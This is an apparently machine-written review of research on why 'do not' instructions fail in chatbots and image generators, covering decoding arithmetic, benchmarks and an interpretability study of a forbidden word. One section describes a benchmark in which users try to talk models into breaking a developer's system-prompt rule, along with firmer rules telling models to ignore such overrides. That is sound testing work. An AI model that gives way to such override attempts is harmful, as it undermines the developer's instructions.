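# Why negative instructions fail in generative models, and what research on human suppression suggests

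## What a negative instruction is and what counts as failure

A negative instruction is a request that a generative model leave something out of its output. People write them to chatbots ("What is the capital of France? Do not say Paris") and image generators ("a desk without a lamp"), and programmers include them in the prompts in their software. The target is the word, object or idea to be left out. Models often produce the target anyway. For example, the chatbot answers "Paris" when it could have answered "the city on the Seine", and the picture of the desk includes a lamp.

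Not all of these failures are trivial. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, mention advertisements that must not show children, product shots without logos and scenes without weapons. One bad output cannot show that the instruction caused the failure by naming the target, though this is a popular explanation and may be true in a given case. The model might have put a lamp on the desk whatever the user wrote.

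### Negation, instructions and thoughts

The word "not" has several uses, and findings about one are easily misapplied to another. In "the dog is not dangerous", it changes what the sentence claims, whereas "do not mention the dog" is an instruction and makes no claim. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) distinguishes negation, which changes the conditions under which a sentence is true, from a suppression instruction, which is meant to keep a concept out of the generated text.

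A model could handle the dog sentence correctly and still fail to leave out "Paris". Rana (2026) argues in *Semantic Gravity Wells* that something like this happens. The instruction often lowers the word's probability without removing it, which Rana takes as a sign that the model comprehends the prohibition but fails to comply. However, adding an unrelated sentence might also have lowered the probability, so the drop alone may not show comprehension.

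Suppressing a thought is also different from following a negative instruction. Psychologists have studied thought suppression since 1987, when Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear. Someone told not to say "Paris" can think about Paris and still comply, so the nearest human counterpart to a negative instruction is withholding speech.

In an image prompt, every description is also an instruction about what to draw. Gautam and colleagues count as negations "no streetlights", "unlit" and even "dirty" in place of "clean". A user who types "an unlit lamp" wants a lamp that is off, so the target of the negation is an attribute rather than an object. These negations all appear in the ordinary prompt. Many image tools also have a separate field, the negative prompt, where the user lists things to avoid, and it works by a different mechanism.

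### How a language model picks its words

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token v is exp(z_v) divided by the sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u, where z_v is the score of token v. After "The capital of France is", the model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris".

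Choosing a token is a separate step. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, pictures it as throwing a dart randomly at a line of length one. Each candidate token has a piece of the line as long as its probability, and the piece the dart hits determines the next token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the computation. Greedy decoding skips the dart and always takes the longest piece. Temperature makes the pieces either more equal or less equal in length before the throw, and truncation discards the shortest ones.

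These decoding settings affect how many failures are counted. Suppose a prohibition cuts the probability of "Paris" to 0.40 and the next-best answer has 0.35. Plain sampling produces "Paris" in 40% of answers, and greedy decoding produces it every time. If the next-best answer has 0.45 instead, greedy decoding never produces "Paris".

The instruction "Do not say Paris" adds a few tokens to the model's context, which only shift the scores of possible next tokens without banning any of them. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so the target keeps some chance of appearing at every step unless truncation removes it. A 1% chance hardly matters in a one-word answer. But over a hundred tokens, if each carried an independent 1% chance, the target would appear at least once in about 63% of outputs.

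The scores come out of a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the standard design. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds two updates to it:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so "capital of France", "do not" and the forbidden "Paris" can all affect the position where the answer begins. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Researchers have likened it to a memory lookup, in which a pattern in the vector triggers stored content that the network adds to the vector. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher that token's logit.

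Because the updates add up, an analyst can estimate how much each component pushed a given word up or down, though a normalisation step makes the estimate approximate. The same arithmetic explains how an instruction can have a large effect and still fail. Suppose the only possible answers are "Paris" and one rival, and "Paris" leads by 4 logits. Its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%. An instruction that reduces the lead by 3 logits leaves that probability at about 73%. The rival becomes the likelier answer only if the reduction exceeds 4 logits; a reduction of 6 lowers the probability of "Paris" to about 12%.

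### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. In training, the developer mixes noise into real images in varying amounts, and the network learns to predict the noise in each mixture. The noisy image is x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where x₀ is the original image, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. To generate an image, the trained network receives pure noise and estimates the noise in it, and a sampling program uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner version. Repeating this step many times produces a new image. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

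The user controls what the picture shows through a text encoder, a second network that turns the prompt into a set of vectors. The denoising network, trained on images paired with captions, takes in these vectors at every step along with the noisy image. Attention again links the text to the picture. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes how the half-formed picture determines what the network looks for in the text.

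In "a desk without a lamp", the word "lamp" contributes its own vectors even though "without" precedes it. The encoder uses context, so these vectors can differ from those for "a desk with a lamp". But for the instruction to work, the difference must survive encoding, and the denoising network must have learned that it means leaving something out. Image generation usually also uses classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that strengthens the prompt's influence.

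Testers can often directly compute the probability that a language model will output "Paris", but they can't do this for lamps in an image generator's output, so they have to generate many images and check them for lamps.

### Under-suppression, backfire, inversion and rebound

Suppose an image generator draws a lamp in 60% of pictures when the prompt is just "a desk". This rate is the no-mention baseline, which is how often the target appears when the prompt neither asks for it nor forbids it. The user then adds "without a lamp". The result is under-suppression if the rate falls only to 40% or stays at 60%, and backfire if it rises to 70%. A user who gets a picture with a lamp can't tell from that picture which failure occurred.

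Two other failures, inversion and rebound, need different comparisons. In inversion, the target appears when the user forbids it and is absent when the user asks for it. In research on people, rebound means that people who have stopped suppressing thoughts of the target have more of them than people who never suppressed them. The equivalent setup for a model would be a conversation in which the user forbids a word and later lifts the ban.

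| Failure | Comparison | Invented rates |
|---|---|---|
| Under-suppression | Target forbidden, against no mention | 40% against 60% |
| Backfire | Target forbidden, against no mention | 70% against 60% |
| Inversion | Target forbidden, against target requested | 80% against 5% |
| Rebound | After a ban has ended, against no ban at any time | 75% against 60% |

How much under-suppression is tolerable depends on the use. A fall from 60% to 40% removes a third of the lamps. That might satisfy someone furnishing a mock-up, but the same reduction would be useless for an advertisement that must not show children.

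The baseline also limits which failures can show up. "Paris" is already close to certain as the answer to the question about France, so an instruction can hardly make it likelier. Tests for backfire therefore need targets that were improbable to begin with. Sample size matters too. With 20 pictures per prompt, the gap between 60% and 70% is two pictures, which is well within chance.

Rana applies the no-mention comparison to single words. Rana asks the model a question to be answered in one English word, then repeats the question with a ban on the expected answer. Rana calls the probability of that answer without the ban semantic pressure, P₀, and its probability with the ban P₁. If the probability fell from 0.95 to 0.60, the suppression would be too weak. A rise from 0.10 to 0.40 would be what Rana calls priming, where mentioning the word acts as a cue for it.

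Ramnauth and Scassellati use five matched conditions. For example, the prompt "Describe an arctic environment" is given alone or followed by a request to include a white bear, a ban on mentioning one, a ban on alluding to one by description, or a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers. In their tests of the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 17 concepts, the target appeared by name in 10.0% of outputs when the prompt was given alone, 48.3% when the prompt requested it, 12.3% when the ban concerned something else, and none under a direct ban. The direct ban seems to have lowered the rate by 48 points compared with the request, but by only 10 compared with the prompt alone, the largest drop possible from that baseline. The zero may also result from how they selected outputs. They exclude outputs that name the target from their analyses of the suppression conditions, and if they did the same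 for this count, it could only have been zero.

Other studies use other comparisons, and their results do not always answer the reader's question. Gautam and colleagues compare each negated prompt with a positive one, such as "a desk without a lamp" with a desk that has one, and measure the difference in how strongly the target shows up. This design is well suited to detecting inversion. It also identifies a case they label "always absent", where the generator rarely draws the object even on request, so its absence under a ban does not show that the instruction worked. But the design cannot distinguish under-suppression from backfire, because it does not include a prompt that leaves the object unmentioned. If lamps appear in 95% of pictures on request and 70% under a ban, the difference is 25 points whatever the no-mention rate is. Yet the instruction helped a little if that rate is 90%,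 and backfired if it is 60%.

"Rebound" is the term most easily misread. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tell a model not to mention something, insert distracting text of varying length, and then measure the target's probability. Their rebound measure compares that probability with its average after the longest distractors, when they assume the instruction has lost most of its force. The ban never ends, so this is not rebound in the psychologists' sense, and it need not be backfire either. Suppose the target has a probability of 30% shortly after the instruction, 20% after a very long distractor, and 60% in text with no instruction. The measure is log₂(0.30/0.20), about 0.58 bits, which counts as rebound even though the instruction has halved the target's probability. Mann and colleagues also report a second score that does test for backfire, by comparing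 the text containing the ban with a neutral text of the same length.

### How common negative instructions are

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 different prompts from public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They used a language model to split each prompt into separate instructions and label them. About 31% of the prompts contain at least one negative instruction, but only 7% of all instructions are negative. These figures imply that prompts with any negative instructions have roughly one and a half on average.

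Hardly any resemble the Paris example. In 99.5% of cases the negative instruction is a condition attached to the main task, such as "don't make the answers too long" or an order not to translate an Indonesian text. Basmov and colleagues read these conditions as a record of what programmers have had to guard against, including wordiness and invented facts. If that is right, people tend to forbid what models already do unprompted, so the no-mention baseline in real use will often be high.

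The labels look reliable enough for these totals. In a manual check of 728 instructions, 98.6% had the correct label. The model had wrongly marked six restrictions without any negation as negative and missed four negative instructions, so the errors nearly cancel. The sample covers only Python files that use one of two common programming interfaces. It leaves out companies' private code, ordinary chatbot conversations and collections of prompts for image generators.

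## Tests of whether language models obey "do not" less well than "do"

The earliest of these tests gave a model a statement with a word missing, rather than an instruction, and checked whether "not" changed the word it chose. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in blanks, on pairs such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", which came from a 1983 experiment on people.

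Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger version with 42,867 negated statements. BERT's first choice after "Birds can" was "fly", and it was still "fly" after "Birds cannot", with a slightly higher probability. In the largest group, of about 20,000 facts, the bigger of two BERT models kept the same first choice in 45% of cases when the statement was negated, and a version of ELMo, an older model, did so in 89%. The right answers to a statement and its negation should not overlap, so nearly all of these repeats are errors.

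However, BERT could learn the difference. When Kassner and Schütze trained a fresh copy on artificial sentences, half of them negated, it did badly on new ones. But after further training to sort true sentences from false ones, it made no mistakes.

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, tested negation in instructions rather than statements. They took nine sets of questions and asked models for either the correct answer or an incorrect one. Larger versions of GPT-3 did better on the ordinary prompts and worse on the negated ones, and the average of the two stayed near 50%, as it would if the models overlooked the word "incorrect". On questions with two options, a model that overlooked the word and scored 80% on the ordinary prompts would score 20% on the negated ones. A more knowledgeable model would score 90% and 10%, so its lower score on the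 negated prompts would not mean that it handled negation worse.

Three 13-year-olds also did some of the tasks, and the best method for models fell 31.3 points short of them. However, the nine negated prompts ask for something incorrect, inappropriate or unnatural, which is an unusual task rather than a prohibition. None of them contains "do not".

### Why larger models did worse, and then better

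Inverse scaling occurs when larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find such tasks. One entry, NeQA, consists of negated two-choice questions, such as "Child does not want?" with the options "love" and "marriage".

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain the results by splitting the task into two skills. In simplified form, let p be the chance that a model can answer the original question and q the chance that it takes account of the negation. Then

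accuracy = q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p)

If a model never recognizes negation, improving its question answering from 60% to 90% lowers its accuracy on negated questions from 40% to 10%. If it always recognizes negation, the same improvement raises that accuracy from 60% to 90%. When Zhang and colleagues measured the two skills separately, question answering improved steadily with model size, while recognition of negation stayed low and then jumped. A family of models could therefore get worse at negated questions with size and later recover. Better prompts made the jump come at smaller sizes. Accuracy fell with size in three of four model families when the prompt held only the question, but rose in all four when it included worked examples with reasoning.

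*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) warned that recovery did not always mean good performance, since even the best model scored close to chance on many of the contest's tasks. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were no better at noticing negation, or were worse, unless developers had trained them to follow instructions, as they now do with nearly all chatbots.

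### Negated questions and forbidden words in 2026

Recent models still sometimes answer a negated question as if the "not" were missing. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" It counted only cases in which the model had correctly answered the same question without "not". Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to the negated question 71% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

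These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary users. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. The question also doesn't forbid anything, so it doesn't directly test whether models obey "do not".

The party game Taboo comes closer to a negative instruction. A player describes a word without using five related words printed on a card, which are usually the first ones to come to mind. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian cards to two fairly small models and included a baseline in which the prompt did not mention the forbidden words. In that baseline, 34.0% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions happened to follow the rules. When the prompt listed the words and banned them, 91.2% did. With the ban,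 gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, it reached 72.2%, up from a baseline of 24.7%.

So prohibitions can work well even against words that a model would otherwise use most of the time. But testing whether they work less well than positive instructions requires comparing a "do" and a "do not" that call for the same behavior.

### One word-count rule in ten wordings

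*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, called WISE. It has 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each requiring an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The versions of each request differ only in the sentence that states the length. Thirteen models from seven providers answered every version three times, and a program counted the words in the whole visible output, including any heading or introductory phrase.

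The main comparison leaves out two Gemini models, whose saved outputs averaged about three words even when the rule required twelve. The results for the other eleven models are below, where N is the required number.

| Wording of the rule | Outputs with the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
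| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

Four of these figures come from a second run, in which the positive wording scored 49.2%, almost the same as before. The plain "do not" scored about 10 points lower than the positive wording (95% interval 4 to 17), while "do not fail to" scored no lower.

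People rarely misread the wordings. Five annotators judged six of them, and for each one, at least 90% of the judgments were that it required exactly N words. The annotators were unanimous about "no length other than N words", yet that wording lowered the models' compliance by 12 points.

Zhan and colleagues also tried two more positive wordings on nine of the models. These nine scored 54.9% with the original positive sentence, 48.2% with a longer one, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words", and only 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". The last score is barely better than the 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Negation may therefore not explain most of the 21-point gap between the original sentence and the negative one, because the positive sentence with the number at the end scored 18 points below the original,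 a drop that the common advice to phrase rules positively would not have prevented.

The controls do not completely rule out negation as a cause, because two drops of similar size can have different causes. The averages also hide opposite effects in individual models. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the positive sentence that puts the number last 21.7% of the time and with the "avoid" sentence 5.0% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 complied 35.7% and 83.0% of the time, respectively.

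The order of the table hints at another explanation. The three most successful wordings all contain the phrase "exactly N words", and two of those are double negatives. The next four contain "N words" without "exactly". The three worst end in a bare number, as does the low-scoring positive sentence. Models may be responding largely to a familiar phrase, which negative wordings tend to break up. This explanation would need its own experiment, because it comes from looking back at a handful of sentences that also differ in other ways.

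The plain "do not" generally hurt weaker models more. Mistral Small fell from 24.7% on the positive wording to 7.7%, and Kimi K2.6 fell from 34.3% to 17.3%. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the best score on the positive wording, fell from 82.3% to 78.3%, while GPT-5.5 rose from 62.7% to 67.0%. Each figure comes from 300 outputs, so changes of about four points could easily be chance. Model strength doesn't fully explain the difference, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on the positive wording, at 55.0%, but lost 25 points.

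Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison with other rules. When an answer had to contain a given keyword exactly once, six models complied 77.4% of the time with the positive wording, 55.3% with the "do not" wording and 44.3% with the "avoid" wording. Across seven models, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% under the positive wording to 58.9% under "avoid", and repeated use became rarer. The opposite would be expected if naming a word in a negative sentence made models more likely to say it. The models seem to have treated a rule about how often to use the word as a ban on using it.

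With a looser rule that allowed any length from 8 to 12 words, the differences shrank: 89.4% for the positive wording, 85.8% for "do not" and 80.6% for "avoid". On a rule about data format, the models did better with "avoid" (20.6%) than with the positive wording (13.1%). But that reversal comes almost entirely from GPT-4o mini, which scored 7.0% with the positive wording and 55.0% with "avoid". The other five models average about 14% on both wordings.

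### Prohibitions and requirements in long conversations

WISE varies the wording of its rules, but none of them require a model to leave out particular content. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compared requirements with prohibitions. A model plays an assistant that helps engineers investigate a software fault. In its second turn, it reads a policy with eight formatting rules: three requirements and five prohibitions. After more turns of investigation, the user asks for a detailed written summary of the incident, and a program checks the summary against every rule. The request comes at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. The 4,416 trials covered twelve models, usually with 30 trials for each combination of model, turn and condition.

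Mistral Large 3 obeyed "no bullet points" in 73% of its summaries when the request came at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number in every summary. Gamage concludes that models obey prohibitions less often as a conversation gets longer but continue to meet requirements.

The results for individual rules, which Gamage recorded for only four of the twelve models, are less clear. Gemma 4 31B broke no rule in this condition and used bullet points in 2 of 185 trials in a condition with more text to read. The table gives compliance at turn 5 and turn 25 for the other three models.

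| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| End with a fixed sign-off | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
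| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

The models continued to obey most prohibitions. Compliance fell sharply only for the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral, the ban on code blocks. Qwen usually omitted the required sign-off at every stage, and at turn 5 Nemotron obeyed every prohibition more often than any requirement. The general claim therefore depends heavily on one rule, the ban on bullet points.

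Bullet points may be hard to avoid. Gamage rates the ban on them and the requirement to include the incident number as equally difficult, but did not measure how often the models use bullet points when no rule mentions them. That rate could be very high for a detailed technical summary, whereas a summary may never need the word "however". The two kinds of rule also give a model different chances to fail, because the incident number only has to appear once, anywhere, while each new line of a long summary is another opportunity to start a list.

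### Why compliance might fall as a conversation grows

Gamage favours an explanation called attention dilution. As the conversation grows, the prohibition gets a smaller share of the model's attention, until it is too weak to override a habit. In an analysis across the models, the amount of text in the context predicted failures, but the number of turns did not.

To test whether added text dilutes the bullet-point rule, Gamage ran a second condition that included descriptions of 20 software tools, about 10,000 tokens. In Qwen 3.5, compliance at turn 5 was 10% with the descriptions and 60% without them, as dilution would predict. The results for Mistral Large 3 fit less well. The descriptions lowered its compliance at turn 5 from 73% to 50% but made no difference at turns 10 and 13. At turn 16, compliance was 43% with the descriptions and 33% without, a gap small enough to be chance. If the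 amount of text alone were weakening the rule, the descriptions should have lowered compliance at those later turns too.

A third condition replaced the tool descriptions with neutral padding of similar length, to test whether length alone caused the failures. The padding accounted for 38% of the descriptions' effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the descriptions mattered more than their length. Gamage did not run this control on Mistral, Qwen or Nemotron, the models behind the claim about prohibitions. For Gemini and Llama, Gamage recorded only whether the model broke any rule, not whether that rule was a prohibition.

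The rival explanation is self-reinforcement, in which the model copies its own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy in the next one. A reply without bullet points is a less conspicuous example, and a single lapse leaves a list in the conversation for the model to imitate. If this explanation is right, the model would follow a requirement more reliably the more often it had done so, but would keep breaking a prohibition after the first lapse.

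Gamage objects that some requirements were unstable even though they had the same chance to reinforce themselves. But Nemotron's results look like reinforcement: it included the incident number in 37% of summaries at turn 5, 83% at turn 10 and 100% at turn 25. Mistral's steady decline regardless of added text also fits this explanation. Reinforcement and dilution may both contribute, and Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate them. Replacing the model's earlier replies with ones that obey every rule could help separate them. If bullet points still appeared at turn 25, dilution would be the better explanation.

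### Repeating a rule and making it firmer

Under either explanation, a reminder might help. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, and states that this restores compliance, but does not report testing it. These intervals are also too long to keep compliance high, because they come from the point at which compliance with the bullet-point rule drops to 50%. Even if each reminder worked perfectly, about half of the replies just before the next one could break the rule. With the tool descriptions present, Qwen's compliance had already fallen to 10% by turn 5.

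The evidence on firmer wording is better. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested what happens when a user directly asks a model to break a rule in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. For example, the developer forbids the word "example" and the user asks the model to say it. They wrote the rule at three levels of firmness for each of 99 such scenarios and ran the scenarios on 32 model configurations.

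Mean compliance was 78.3% with a plainly stated rule and 93.2% with extra clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. Weaker models had the most room to improve. Qwen 3 235B rose from 33.1% to 70.6%, while GPT 5.4 started at 98.4%. The scenarios include both prohibitions and requirements, such as answering only in a given language, so the gain isn't specific to "do not".

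The firmest version also told the model to refuse in prescribed words, and mean compliance fell back to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass at this level, a model had to keep the original rule and also give the scripted refusal, so a model that left out the forbidden word but declined in its own words would count as a failure. The drop therefore doesn't show that too much emphasis backfires, because some of it may come from models failing to obey a "do", the instruction to use the prescribed words.

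## Tracing one forbidden word through a language model

Counting broken rules shows how often prohibitions fail, but explaining the failures requires examining the model's computation. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot model with 7 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. In the first version of the paper, which contained errors, Rana attributed most failures to the instruction's mention of the forbidden word. Rana reran the experiments, and the corrected results do not support that explanation.

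The experiment used 2,500 prompts, each with one expected answer. Some were idioms ("Spill the ...", expecting "beans"), facts or everyday knowledge ("A hammer is used to drive in ...", expecting "nails"). Others were surreal sentences in which the expected word was sometimes improbable. Each prompt began with "Answer with one word", and the second condition added a ban on the expected word, such as "Do not use the word 'beans' in your answer". Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all, and used a program to search them for the banned word.

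### How failures rise with semantic pressure

Semantic pressure, P₀, is the probability of the forbidden word without the ban, and P₁ is its probability with the ban. Suppression is the difference, P₀ − P₁. If the ban lowers the probability of "beans" from 0.90 to 0.30, suppression is 0.60. If suppression is negative, the ban has backfired by making the word more likely.

The higher the pressure, the more often the model broke the ban. Rana fitted this curve to the results:

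failure rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

At P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the curve gives about 6%. At P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the curve gives about 39%. The table compares the curve's value at the middle of each range with the failures Rana observed.

| Semantic pressure | Curve at the midpoint | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 6% | 5.4% |
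| 0.2 to 0.4 | 11% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 17% | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 27% | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 39% | 43.9% |

The curve rises smoothly, but the observed rate hardly changes between a pressure of 0.4 and 0.8 and then doubles. Only 391 of the 2,500 prompts in the first version had a pressure between 0.2 and 0.8. The curve therefore mostly joins two large clusters, one of improbable words and one of nearly certain words, and is less reliable for the words in between.

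The ban greatly reduced the use of nearly certain words, those the model would otherwise have given with a probability of at least 80%, but they still appeared in 44% of answers. Because of this under-suppression, Rana recommends checking the output for such words as well as forbidding them.

At low pressure, the curve never falls below 5%, even for a word the model would never have said. Taken literally, it predicts that forbidding a word makes it more likely whenever its pressure is below about 6%. This prediction may come from the choice of formula, because σ cannot reach zero. The observed rate of 5.4% in the lowest range doesn't show whether the effect is real, because that range includes words with pressures from nearly zero to almost 20%.

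Pressure may not be the only cause of the rise. "Paris" is the only correct one-word answer to the question about France, so the model has to break the ban or give a wrong answer. A surreal sentence can end in many ways. Prompts with high pressure therefore also tend to lack an acceptable alternative. Longer answers leave room for a paraphrase, which may partly explain why the models in the Taboo game of Candussio and colleagues usually avoided the forbidden words.

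### Where the forbidden word pulls ahead

A language model converts only its final layer's vector into scores for words. Nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced the logit lens, which applies the same conversion to the vector at an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of which word the model would choose if it stopped there. A low score for a word doesn't prove that the model hasn't settled on it, since a middle layer may hold the information in a form that the conversion doesn't pick up.

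Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Using the logit lens, Rana found that failures and successes look alike until the last six layers (22 to 27), where the forbidden word's probability rises in both but much more in the failures.

Rana used direct logit attribution to see which parts of the model produce the climb. For each layer, this method estimates how much the layer's updates directly raised or lowered the forbidden word's logit. It misses any effect an update has through later layers.

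| Push on the forbidden word, in logits | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward networks | +12.4 | +9.7 |
| Attention | −0.8 | −1.2 |

In both groups, feed-forward networks strongly raise the forbidden word's score and attention weakly lowers it. The net increase is 11.6 logits in failures and 8.5 in successes, and most of the difference comes from the feed-forward networks. This fits the view of these networks as a memory lookup, in which "capital of France" retrieves "Paris" whether or not the user has forbidden it. These increases don't translate directly into probabilities, because the same layers also raise the scores of rival words.

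A more basic reason for caution is that Rana sorted the prompts into failures and successes by the model's answers. The failures are therefore mostly prompts on which the forbidden word got a high score. A score is a sum of updates, so some of those updates had to be larger than in the successes. Attribution locates the difference in the late feed-forward networks, but it can't explain why they raised the word's score more on some prompts than on others.

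Sorting by outcome affects the comparison of suppression in the same way. In the first version, the ban lowered the target's probability by 22.8 points in successes and only 5.2 in failures. If every word started at 90%, and the ban lowered a random half of them to 80% and the other half to 20%, a model answering each prompt once would show average suppression of 58 points among the successes and 22 among the failures. Suppression would really be weaker in the failures, even though the prompts had no effect on it.

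Activation patching is meant to get closer to causes. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and checks how the answer changes. In the first version, Rana used 769 prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8 and copied the state from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time. Copying at layers 0 to 22 lowered the target's probability, while copying at layers 24 to 27 raised it by up to 7 points. Rana concluded that the last layers cause the failures.

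That conclusion goes too far, because the state at a late layer contains everything the earlier layers contributed, so copying it doesn't isolate the late layers' contribution. At the last layer, copying the state replaces the prediction made under the ban with the prediction made without it. An increase there means that the ban had been lowering the word's probability, which was already clear from P₀ and P₁.

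### Whether naming the word made it likelier

In the first version of the paper on why negative constraints backfire, Rana attributed 87.5% of failures to priming, in which mentioning the forbidden word acts as a cue. Rana counted a failure as priming if the model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not", or if the ban had raised the word's probability.

Rana had looked for these signs only in the failures. The corrected version also reports them for the successes:

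| Sign of priming | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| Ban raised the word's probability | 27.2% | 12.8% |

The attention pattern was slightly more common when the model obeyed, so it cannot explain why the model disobeyed. It may only reflect that "Paris" is more informative than "do not". Attention is also a weak guide to influence, because it measures how much one position draws on another, not what the model does with the information.

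The second sign is direct evidence of backfire, and it was about twice as common in failures as in successes. But in at least 72.8% of prompts, the ban did not raise the word's probability, whatever the mix of failures and successes. Even when the ban failed, it usually lowered the probability too little or not at all.

Mentioning the word may not have caused the increase in the minority of prompts where its probability rose, since any extra sentence changes a model's predictions somewhat. Rana compared the ban with no ban, rather than with a ban on an unrelated word, such as "Do not use the word 'pineapple'". If that sentence had also raised the probability of "beans" in 15% of prompts, there would be little reason to attribute the increase to priming.

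Steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state to change its behavior, gives better evidence that a ban carries a trace of the word. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) computed such vectors from instructions to exclude a particular word. When projected onto the model's vocabulary, many of them gave the excluded word a high score, though those for "adult" and "hypothesis" did not. Subtracting the vector for including a word kept it out of the text more reliably than adding the vector for excluding it. So a model's internal representation of "exclude X" often points partly towards X. In an ordinary prompt, later layers can still counteract this, and in most of Rana's prompts the ban did not make the word more likely overall.

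A model can obey a ban on a word and still represent the concept internally. Ramnauth and Scassellati recovered forbidden concepts from the internal states of models that had avoided the word.

### Errors in the first version

For the question about Brazil's currency, the first version lists a suppression of 0.92 and a remaining probability of 0.82, which would require an impossible starting probability of 1.74. The formula for P₀ may be the cause. It adds the probabilities of different ways of writing the answer, including both "Paris" and "Paris." with a full stop. An answer that begins with "Paris" may continue with the full stop, so the formula counts some answers twice. The first version also states that Rana kept only prompts with a pressure of at least 0.20, but 1,193 of its 2,500 prompts fall below that.

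The main behavioral result held in the rerun. The failure rate fell from 9.1% to 5.4% in the lowest range of pressure and from 46.3% to 43.9% in the highest, and the fitted curve became somewhat steeper.

The account of the mechanism changed more. The first version measured each component's push as a change in probability and found that the last feed-forward network pushed four times as hard in failures as in successes. In the corrected figures, which use logits, the push from feed-forward networks is only about 1.3 times as large in failures. Probabilities exaggerate the contrast because adding one logit raises a 50% probability to 73% but a 1% probability to only 2.7%. The first version also reported that attention opposed the word more strongly in failures. In the corrected figures, attention opposes it more strongly in successes, as expected if attention helps the model obey.

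### Negation inside other models

Qwen2.5-7B is small by current standards, and its late layers may not be typical. The closest studies of other models use negated questions or descriptions instead of forbidden words.

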